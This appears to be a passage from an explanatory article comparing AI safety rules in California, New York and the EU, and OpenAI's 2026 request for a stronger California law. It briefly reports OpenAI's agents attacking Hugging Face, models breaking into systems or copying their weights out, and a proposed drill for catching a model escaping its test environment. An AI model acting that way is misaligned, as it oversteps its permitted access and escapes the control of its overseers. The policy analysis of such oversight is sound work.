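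Gallagher accepts that policymakers probably shouldn't write technical standards, but she doesn't think companies should write the standards that bind them. She points to American accounting, where an expert nonprofit sets the rules and a federal regulator oversees it. Gillian Hadfield and Jack Clark have proposed a similar system for AI, in which the government decides what results it wants and licensed private bodies compete to develop ways of achieving them. These bodies would have to attract scarce experts away from AI companies, and if companies could choose which body to use, the most lenient one might get the most business, as in Gujarat.

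### What New York and the EU ask for

New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, is similar to California's law. According to Kodama and Chen (2026) in *Frontier AI safety regulations*, a guide for AI companies' staff, the two main differences are that New York requires more detailed frameworks and gives developers 72 hours to report serious incidents, compared with 15 days in California. Requiring more detail makes it harder to comply by writing a heading and a sentence, but the developer still chooses the content. Among the states, Illinois is the model for compulsory audits.

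The European Union goes further. Its Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI sets out how a developer can comply with the EU AI Act. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI have signed its safety and security chapter. Meta has not, so it must show compliance another way and can expect more questions from the regulator. The Code applied from August 2025, with enforcement due to begin a year later.

| Subject | California's SB 53 | EU Code of Practice |
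|---|---|---|
| Computation that brings a model under the rules | More than 10²⁶ | 10²⁵ or more |
| Protection of model weights | Describe the company's practices and follow them | Protect at least against insiders and against outside attackers other than states |
| Outside evaluation | Describe the company's approach and disclose how far outsiders took part | Required for a new model, unless it counts as "similarly safe or safer" |
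| Theft of model weights | Report within 15 days if it causes death or injury | Report within 5 days |

As the last row shows, SB 53 defines unauthorised access to a model's weights as a "critical safety incident" only when it results in death or bodily injury. If a criminal group stole the weights of a dangerous model, that rule would not require the developer to tell California until somebody was hurt, by which time it would be too late to prepare.

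The Code's rule on weights sets a minimum that a company cannot lower by changing its own definitions. Anthropic narrowed its ASL-3 standard in 2025 to exclude sophisticated insiders, but a signatory's security goal has to cover insiders, and even the possibility that a model copies itself out of the company. The Code lets the company decide which measures are "appropriate", so a company can still argue about how skilled an insider the measures have to stop.

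The Code's rules on evaluation are fairly demanding too. Outside evaluators should get adequate staff, computing power and access to the model, which may include a version with most safeguards removed. The Code recommends giving them at least 20 working days, or about four weeks, before release. That is a long time for a company like OpenAI, which released GPT-5.6 in July 2026 and GPT-6 Astra in September. The evaluators could do some of their work while the company finished its own tests, but the delay will still matter to a company racing a rival.

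The Code, like the companies' frameworks, uses words such as "adequate" and "appropriate" throughout, but under the Code a regulator can challenge a company's interpretation of them. Signatories must send their frameworks to the European AI Office, which judges whether they meet the Code's criteria, whereas California's attorney general can only hold a developer to the framework it has written. The Code could still fail as New York's hiring law did if the office lacks the staff to question what it receives. A company could also avoid outside evaluation by arguing that its new model is "similarly safe or safer", so the office would need to check those claims especially closely.

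OpenAI's risk tiers cover the same four categories as the European Code, including harmful manipulation, which SB 53 does not mention. The Code evidently influenced what OpenAI put in its framework, but that influence was limited, since the tiers were still missing from OpenAI's system cards.

### OpenAI asks for a stronger law

OpenAI lobbied against SB 53 in 2025. In August 2026, a month after its agents attacked Hugging Face, it asked California to strengthen the law. It wanted the state to require developers to monitor new models during training and testing for serious incidents, such as breaking into computer systems or obtaining confidential information, and to strengthen security requirements throughout development (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents*).

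These proposals would partly remove companies' incentive to write vague frameworks, because the statute would impose the duties regardless of what a company had written. They also address a danger that arises before release, when the public has no system card to read. They would be expensive, however. OpenAI said its own new safeguards had required "substantial engineering work" and had caused "great cost and delays" to its research.

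Darren Kimura, who runs a company that sells AI control systems, thinks the request may also serve OpenAI's interests. OpenAI has already paid for the safeguards, so it would lose little if the law required them, but smaller competitors would have to find the money. OpenAI itself warned in 2025 that young companies often cannot afford to comply with regulation. The objection is weaker if the new duties apply only to developers with over $500 million in revenue, as most of SB 53 does. Kimura also accepts that the protections may be necessary even if they benefit OpenAI.

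Anthropic, which endorsed SB 53, also wants more than the law requires. It writes in its *Policy on the AI Exponential* that transparency alone is "no longer sufficient" and that governments need a larger role. It also opposes letting Congress override state laws unless the federal replacement is at least as strong as Anthropic's own proposal. The White House had recommended in March 2026 that Congress override state laws without creating any federal requirement for safety frameworks.

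A duty to monitor could still be easy to satisfy. In February, OpenAI was already monitoring its models' internal use, but only after the fact, which it said could not prevent harm. Such a system might satisfy a law that simply required "monitoring". California could instead require a developer to demonstrate, in a surprise exercise run by outsiders, that it can notice a model trying to leave its test environment and shut the model down within a few minutes. The developer would need staff on call and software that can interrupt its experiments, and false alarms would sometimes waste expensive computing time.
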